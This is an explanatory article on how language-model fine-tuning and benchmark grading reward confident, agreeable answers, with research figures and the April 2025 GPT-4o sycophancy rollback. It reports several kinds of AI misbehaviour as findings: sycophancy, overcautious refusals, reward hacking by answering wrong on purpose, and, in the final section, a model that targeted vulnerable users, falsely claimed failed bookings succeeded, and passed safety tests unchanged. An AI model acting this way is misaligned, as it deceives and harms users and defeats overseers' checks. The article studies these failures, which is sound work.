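# How language-model training rewards confident, compliant answers, and whether it can teach models to weigh social effects

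## How fine-tuning scores a model's answers

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns it into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude. In much of this training, the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scorer can be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or code that checks for the correct result.

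Critics argue that fine-tuning rewards confident compliance, which means giving users the answer, agreement or action they asked for without expressing doubt, objecting or refusing. An answer likely to displease the person who gets it, such as a disagreement, a criticism, an "I don't know" or a refusal, gets a lower score immediately, while its benefits may come later and go to somebody else. Those benefits are part of the answer's downstream social effects, meaning what happens to the user's relationships, to other people or to society after someone acts on it. Whether the critics are right depends on where the scores come from and what information goes into them.

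### The stages of training

Pre-training produces a model that mainly continues text. In an example from Lambert's (2025) fine-tuning textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

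Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still predicts the next word, but the text now consists of questions with good answers, and training counts only its predictions of the words in the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose methods were reused for ChatGPT, was fine-tuned on about 10,000 such examples, most of them written by people. Nobody scores the model's own answers at this stage, but it can still learn to be confident and compliant if the examples are.

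Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. For InstructGPT, raters compared answers to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model (some papers call it a preference model), which can score any answer. The assistant then answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored those answers, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to raise the scores of its answers. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert says it succeeds partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

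The raters are often paid workers with long written instructions. Some companies also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products. Other models make a growing share of the judgements, mainly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's costs less than a cent. Developers can give the judging model written guidance. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the judge reads a principle from a list and picks the answer that fits it better. Other developers write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for one prompt.

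Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scores answers with code instead of a rater's opinion. The model solves a mathematics problem or writes a program, and the code awards 1 if the result is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this method standard for models that reason at length before answering. Scoring with code removes the incentive to please a rater, but it still favors guessing if "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer.

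In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages. Tülu 3 was trained on roughly a million example answers, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts, and several developers now train separate specialist models and merge them at the end. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study partly by researchers at Anthropic, that human feedback still plays a central role and that most preference data capture what people want in the short term.

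### From comparisons to a score

A rater says only "this one", so developers need a way to turn choices into numbers. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write x for the prompt, a and b for two answers, and r(x, a) for the score of answer a. Then

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both answers have the same score, each wins half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

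Only the gap between scores matters in this formula, so an answer can win without being good. If both answers flatter the user, the reward model still learns to favor one of them. Training can also ignore how strongly raters prefer an answer. Raters for an early version of Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model's training used only which answer they chose. A rater's serious worry about one answer then counts no more than a slight preference for the other's wording.

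The assistant's own training has a second formula. Let π be the model in training and π_ref the model at the start of this stage. The algorithm looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward of the model's answers y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers want this penalty because the reward model only approximates what they care about. If they optimize too hard for its score, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful than before.

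The formula has an exact solution, in which the odds of the model writing a rather than b are the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β). When β is small, a small difference in score can therefore make the model strongly favour the higher-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It has the same objective as RLHF, including the penalty for drift, so the assistant also learns whatever the comparisons favour.

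In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score, without changing the assistant. Researchers can use this method to find out what kinds of answers a reward model scores highly, because a larger N makes the selection stronger.

### What the score leaves out

The reward has two inputs, the prompt and the answer. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* expresses this in one line of notation.

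The 2025 survey defines the reward model as a function that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single real number. Its inputs don't include anything that happens after the answer.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner's actions affect its later rewards. Lambert's example is a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. It switches the heater on, the room warms, and the new temperature determines the next reward. In standard RLHF, by contrast, the episode ends once the model has answered a prompt from a dataset and received a score. Developers can instead score whole conversations, or reward a model for completing a task of many steps with software tools, but even then the reward covers only the outcomes that somebody chose to measure.

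An answer's effects on other people can still influence the reward through the scorer. A rater may foresee that an answer will hurt someone, care about that, and choose the other answer. A judging model can do the same if its principles or rubric require it. But neither formula guarantees that the reward will reflect these effects.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that relying on raters' foresight is a weakness. The value of advice lies in what happens once the user acts on it, and a rater who judges the answer immediately has to guess at that. The answer can distort the guess, for instance by making a product sound better than it is. Their own measure of value adds up outcomes over the period after the conversation, but it uses only the user's preferences, so other people count only as far as the user cares about them.

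Suppose a user has written an angry message to her sister, who missed their mother's birthday, and asks whether to send it. Reply A says that her anger is justified and polishes the message. Reply B asks what she hopes will happen next and points out that she does not yet know why her sister stayed away. The figures in the table are all invented and assume 100 raters who judge on the spot, a β of 0.5, and a starting model equally likely to write either reply.

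| Invented figures | Raters think only of the user's satisfaction | 30 of A's supporters think of the sister and switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer reply A | 73 | 43 |
| r(x, A) − r(x, B) | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| How often the trained model writes A rather than B | 88% | 36% |

In the middle column, the trained model gives the reply that 73% of raters preferred 88% of the time. The calculation leaves out the sister's hurt on reading the message, her reply or silence, the explanation she never gets to give, and the mother's position between two daughters who no longer speak. The gap in reward would still be 1.0 if the quarrel lasted ten years. The calculation also leaves out good effects, so reply A gets no credit for the fact that an angry message can sometimes ease tension. The right-hand column differs only in what 30 raters considered, but this difference reverses the direction of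 training.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a cluster of about 50 instances in which users had sent family members, partners or people they were dating messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, and some reported that conflicts had escalated or that the other person had blocked them. Such cases were very rare in the data, but the method could detect them only when the user returned to the same conversation and described what had happened, and the recipients had no way to report anything.

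The same researchers tested a reward model directly. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, such as a moral verdict on a question that users should settle for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the team applied best-of-N sampling with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers. That counts against the idea that every reward model pushes towards such answers, though this one did little to prevent them. The test concerned the user's own autonomy, so it provides little evidence about effects on other people, such as a user's sister.

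### Three claims in one criticism

Lambert warns that preference data can give too much weight to being "supportive or confident" and too little to accuracy. A reward could overvalue supportiveness, overvalue confidence or disregard other people without having the other two faults, so each claim needs its own evidence.

Rewards favour confidence if an answer that sounds sure outscores an equally accurate answer that admits doubt. Researchers can test this by keeping an answer's content fixed and varying how certain it sounds. The user need not have an opinion on the matter.

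*Rewards favour agreement.* Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. The natural way to test for it is to keep the question fixed and change what the user believes or hopes to hear. Results on a model's confidence do not show whether it tends to agree with users, because a model can contradict a user confidently or agree while hedging.

Neither tilt is built into the method. Rewarding caution can make a model more cautious, sometimes far too cautious. Some chat models in 2023 had this opposite fault and refused harmless requests. In one of Lambert's examples, a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, on the ground that harming living beings is wrong. Lambert attributes this fault to the balance developers struck in their data and guidelines, not to RLHF itself.

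The claim that rewards ignore effects on others means that the score leaves those effects out, so harm to a user's sister, for example, would not lower it. This omission does damage only when an answer that pleases the user also hurts someone else, which happens rarely with requests for a soup recipe but often with requests for help with a family quarrel. The claim can be tested by holding the user's satisfaction constant, changing what happens to the other person, and checking whether the score changes.

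## Test scores and reward models that favour confident answers

A model that does not know the answer to a factual question can guess, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading language models makes guessing the better policy. They study hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

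### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" as somebody's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, compared with none for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining on any test that gives only ones and zeros and always gives abstention a zero, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

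A penalty for errors changes the best policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where the examiner chooses t between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from giving it. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the level of confidence at which answering starts to pay. If t is 0.75, an error costs 3 points. The model that is 30% sure now expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing and should abstain. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. Examiners of human students have used such penalties for years, for instance in India's JEE entrance exam and in older versions of the American SAT.

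The grading rule can determine which of two models looks better. The first three rows of the table give OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the other rows are calculated from those figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
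| Points if an error costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points if an error costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model when errors carry no penalty, but falls behind once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points per error. Its lead seems to come from guessing more readily. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran both models again, then repeated the test with an instruction to make a best guess. The newer model's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed between 20% and 21%.

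Grading explains only part of the problem, because the errors start in pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. They argue that later training fails to remove such errors because of how models are graded.

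That step also assumes that developers choose their data, methods and finished models with test scores in mind, since a test score does not adjust a model by itself. OpenAI accepts that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. The assumption is plausible, but neither version of the paper measures how strongly test scores influence these choices. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the link is much more direct because the score of one or zero is often the reward itself.

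### Which tests give credit for "I don't know"

For the 2025 paper, the team examined ten influential benchmarks, as the field calls its standard tests. Nine gave no credit for abstaining:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which test knowledge and reasoning
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas
- SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software
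- Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions from dozens of fields

WildBench was the exception, but a weak one. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, the score for a reply that does not help the user, while a "fair" reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Some scoreboards have changed since then. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusing to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, scores it from −100 to 100, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. According to the company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test is now one of nine in the company's headline index, and GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam have moved to a list of legacy tests. Anthropic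 used a similar net score for Claude Opus 4.6, adding one point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer.

This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though it is still only one test among nine. They wanted penalties in the main rankings and expected little from separate hallucination tests that few people look at. With a one-point penalty, a model also still raises its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is a low threshold for a medical question.

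In the 2026 paper, the team tested how a simple safeguard against hallucination would look to a developer under each scoring rule. Each of four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the safeguard would have looked like a mistake on an ordinary leaderboard. When each error lost one point, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also had lower accuracy and higher average scores under the penalty.

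The researchers also tried stating the grading rule in the question so that models could adjust to it. This reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. All four models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but when the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, each model without the safeguard averaged below zero and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### How reward models scored doubt

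Preference training usually has no answer key, so the argument about guessing does not directly apply. A reward model could in principle give a high score to an honest "I'm not sure", but two experiments from 2024, both on open models that are now old, found that reward models favoured confident answers.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one answer is labelled as better. They made two copies of the same answer and added a confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. An instruction in the prompt explained the scale. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, for both the better and the worse answers. When the researchers instead gave the worse answer a high score and the better answer a low one, the models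 chose the worse answer far more often than they had without scores.

Leng and colleagues asked several models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wide spread of ratings, whereas their counterparts with preference training gave mostly high ones.

The team then trained a reward model further, to prefer high stated confidence on better answers and low stated confidence on worse ones. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shrank by 6.44 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The method needs no answer key, which saves the expense of producing one. But without a key, the reward model learns to link confidence with the answers raters prefer,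 which can be wrong.

Few people state their confidence as a number, so the wording of doubt matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The replies named no city, so none could be right or wrong. Plain openings received an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording would mean the plain version wins 99.7% of comparisons.

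The reward model also scored emphatic wording below plain wording, so it did not simply favour the most certain phrasing. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the datasets used to train it, where raters disliked hedging more than they liked certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones, while plain texts slightly outperformed emphatic ones.

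These dataset figures are weaker evidence than the reward scores, because the texts differed in more than their wording. People and models may hedge more when their answers are worse, so raters who rejected hedged texts may have been judging the content. The reward model's penalty was also large even though the bias in the data was small. Bare openings are unlike most of a reward model's training data, which may have exaggerated the penalty.

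The preference for plain wording matters because readers treat plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 US participants the start of an AI system's replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on about 90% of the answers with plain or emphatic openings and to look up about 90% of those with hedged openings.

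Misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. In a longer, 50-round game with feedback after each round, one group saw five wrong answers stated emphatically among the first 20. Even in rounds where the wording matched accuracy, this group chose correctly only 86% of the time. Another group, which had started with five correct answers with unnecessary hedges, reached 98% in the later rounds. The groups were small, but the comparison suggests that users recover more easily from unnecessary hedging than from misplaced confidence.

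Rewarding certainty does not always harm a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted errors and for using certain-sounding words, and found no statistically significant change in its calibration, as measured from its answer probabilities.

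### Errors without a hedge in 2026

Newer models still give users little warning when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version that left out its subject. For instance, "Of which tribe was this chief?" replaced a question that named Geronimo. The researchers recorded whether the models hedged without being asked to rate their confidence.

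In their results, published in November 2026, 75.3% of wrong answers were not hedged. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of errors were emphatic. Most were plain statements, the kind that Zhou's participants trusted as much as emphatic ones. Hedges were somewhat informative, since the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But a user who relied on hedges to spot errors would miss most errors, and 36% of the hedged answers were correct.

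The incomplete questions did not inflate the share of errors without a hedge, which was 77.7% on the complete questions alone. When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Of the answers they did give, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions first mentioned that the subject was missing or stated an assumption about it.

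The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from hedging, because a hedge takes extra words. Sadi and colleagues did not test causes. Their findings fit the argument that training rewards guessing, but pre-training or the instruction could produce the same wording.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is and score that figure along with the answer, rather than penalise every error equally. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

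Calibration alone is a poor goal for a model that should also answer questions. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that adds a point for being right. If c is the stated confidence, then

reward for a correct answer = 1 − (1 − c)²

reward for a wrong answer = −c².

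The table applies this to the model that has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The honest figure of 30% scores highest. In general, a model that states confidence c in an answer with probability p of being right scores p² − (c − p)² on average. The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The first term grows with p, so the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

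This reward equals the model's average result on the penalised test if an examiner picks the threshold t at random and submits the model's answer only when its stated confidence is above t. The probability density of t must be 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones. A model that overstates its confidence ends up answering in rounds where the penalty is too high for its actual chance of being right.

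Tan, Lin and colleagues compared reward functions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). They credit Damani and colleagues as the first to successfully train a model to reason and state calibrated confidence at the same time. Earlier work with proper scoring rules had treated accuracy as secondary. Tan and colleagues also worked out which combined rewards are safe to train on. With an unsafe one, a model can earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly, because it can be very sure that such an answer is wrong.

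Doubling the Brier part of the reward is enough to cause this. The model that is 30% sure, and states that confidence, then has an expected reward of 0.3 × (1 − 2 × 0.49) − 0.7 × (2 × 0.09) = −0.12 points. It can get 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Giving up this way has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the original weights, an honest attempt always has an expected reward above zero.

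The main experiment trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards. In one of the datasets, HotpotQA-Modified, the questions come with a set of source texts from which two have been removed at random, so the model sometimes lacks the information it needs to answer. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

| Reward used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
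| One point for a correct answer, nothing else | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding the ordinary Brier term barely reduced accuracy. Doubling the term cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions and by less on easy ones, as expected from the calculation. Tan and colleagues found answers such as "Unknown" with a stated confidence of 0 in the trained model's replies.

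The ordinary Brier reward also improved calibration. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the model trained only for correctness was the most overconfident of those compared, while the Brier-trained model's stated confidence matched its accuracy well. The trend was mostly the same on other datasets and for two other small models.

On DeepMath-103K, a harder mathematics set, adding the Brier term to the plain reward lowered accuracy by between one and two percentage points. Another reward that is safe according to the theory, a hybrid with a logarithmic penalty, lowered accuracy on that set's easy questions from 53.1% to 33.1%. A safe reward removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but training can still go badly for other reasons. All the models had only a few billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how the largest assistants would respond.

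Whether "Unknown" is a failure depends on what the developer wants. Tan and colleagues count it as a wrong answer and treat its spread as cheating, but it would be the right reply under a penalised test with t = 0.5 if the model were 30% sure. A doctor might prefer a best guess marked "30%", while a member of the public who ignores percentages may be safer with no answer. Tan and colleagues leave this choice to future work. Even for a developer who wants abstention, the doubled reward was a bad way to get it. On DeepMath-103K, it drove accuracy to practically zero even on easy questions, although the model could learn to answer more than half of them.

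### The same price for every error

All these rewards depend on whether an answer is right and on how sure the model said it was. The Brier-based reward deducts 0.64 points for a wrong answer stated with 80% confidence, whether the model invented the meaning of an acronym or overstated how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues (2026) use these two errors to illustrate how much the harm from a falsehood depends on context.

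A developer could set a stricter threshold for the lift question. With t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points, and a model that is 80% sure should abstain. But someone has to decide that the lift question needs a higher threshold than the acronym question. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues considered penalties that reflect likely real-world harm and judged them impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They proposed stating a threshold in each question instead, even an arbitrary one. OpenAI's guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

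The penalty is the same whether there are two passengers in the lift or twenty, and they may never have spoken to the model. Much personal advice cannot be scored for errors at all. There is no answer key for whether a user should send her sister an angry message, so a reward for accurate confidence cannot be calculated for that advice.

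## Training on users' thumbs-up ratings

Personal advice can't be checked against a correct answer, but the person who asked for it can rate it. In April 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it had become too eager to please.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

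According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the danger in terms of the user's own mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but an angry or impulsive user can also hurt other people.

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several rewards at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each reward affects what the model learns. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and included newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. In its early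 assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A new reward can weaken the effect of an old one even if the developer doesn't change the old one. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply one point above a flattering reply, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply two points above the frank one. If v is the weight of the thumbs reward, the frank reply's total lead is 1 − 2v. The table uses these invented scores. As in the earlier example of the angry message, it assumes a β of 0.5 and a starting model equally likely to write either reply.

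| Weight of the thumbs reward (v) | Frank reply's lead | How often the trained model writes the frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 27% |

OpenAI did not disclose the actual reward weights or report a training run with only the thumbs reward removed, which would have isolated the effect of the ratings. It wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The ratings therefore plausibly contributed, but the incident does not prove they were the main cause.

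OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good before the launch. However, the launch process included no test that tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

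OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' concerns. It launched the model, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

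The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn one in the test too. The expert testers judged the model against the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, so they could notice a problem that didn't show up in users' ratings.

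The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. The reward would then cover a longer period but still count only the user's satisfaction.

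In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a launch even if the A/B test results were good.

### What OpenAI trained and measured afterwards

OpenAI's later work also covered emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. On 3 October 2025, the company updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable replies to people in distress by 65–80%. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, and OpenAI trained the model to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to ChatGPT.

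OpenAI also introduced a test in which a language model checks replies against the company's policy on emotional reliance. The Decoder reported that compliance rose from 50% to 97% with the October update. The 50% figure is for the August version of GPT-5, so ChatGPT's default model still broke this policy in half of the test cases more than three months after the GPT-4o rollback.

Outside experts found a smaller improvement when they reviewed more than 1,800 replies on sensitive mental health topics. On average, GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. This comparison covers different models and a wider range of topics, so it does not contradict the automated result.

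The automated score is a poor guide to ordinary use because the test conversations are deliberately difficult. In November 2025, OpenAI described its offline tests as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. For live use, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is over a million people.

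OpenAI has since added a harder test, in which a simulated user responds to the model's replies over a long conversation. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives results for several versions of ChatGPT's model. The right-hand column shows scores from a separate set of difficult conversations, judged by stricter standards for users under 18.

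| Model | Emotional reliance, simulated users | Emotional reliance, under-18 standards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 3.9% of its messages to simulated users, compared with 1.1% for the June model it replaced. OpenAI called the two models largely comparable in these simulations and reported a statistically significant decline only on self-harm. Trials with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies. The company said it would investigate why the simulated and live results differed.

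The scores have not risen steadily. The May update of GPT-5.5 Instant gained 2.3 percentage points with simulated users, but the August models scored about as low as the version before that update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both kinds of test. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored about the same as their predecessors with simulated users.

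All these scores count replies that break a written policy, which is easier to measure than effects on users. They do not show whether people who talk to ChatGPT see less of their friends. A model could also discourage dependence on itself but still be sycophantic, taking the user's side in every quarrel. OpenAI's August results include no separate score for sycophancy.

### A simulation with easily influenced users

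Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They noted that companies had good reasons to want it, since user ratings cost nothing to collect and could help tailor a model to each person. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then updated the model over several rounds using KTO, an algorithm that learns from single ratings instead of comparisons between two answers.

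Some simulated users wanted encouragement for substance abuse, theft or violence. Others wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, asked political questions or wanted to book a trip. The trained model encouraged the harmful plans, left out their risks, and agreed with extreme political views. When users wanted to book a trip, the booking tool failed, but they couldn't see this. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

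In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations. The team therefore repeated the therapy-like experiment with only 2% of users easy to influence. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions implied independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give appropriate advice to everyone else. It still identified the vulnerable users when they were not described as gullible.

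The model could target users in this way because the prompt described them. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can collect good ratings from the vulnerable users without losing any from the others.

Common safety checks would have missed the change. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

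Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded. But the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

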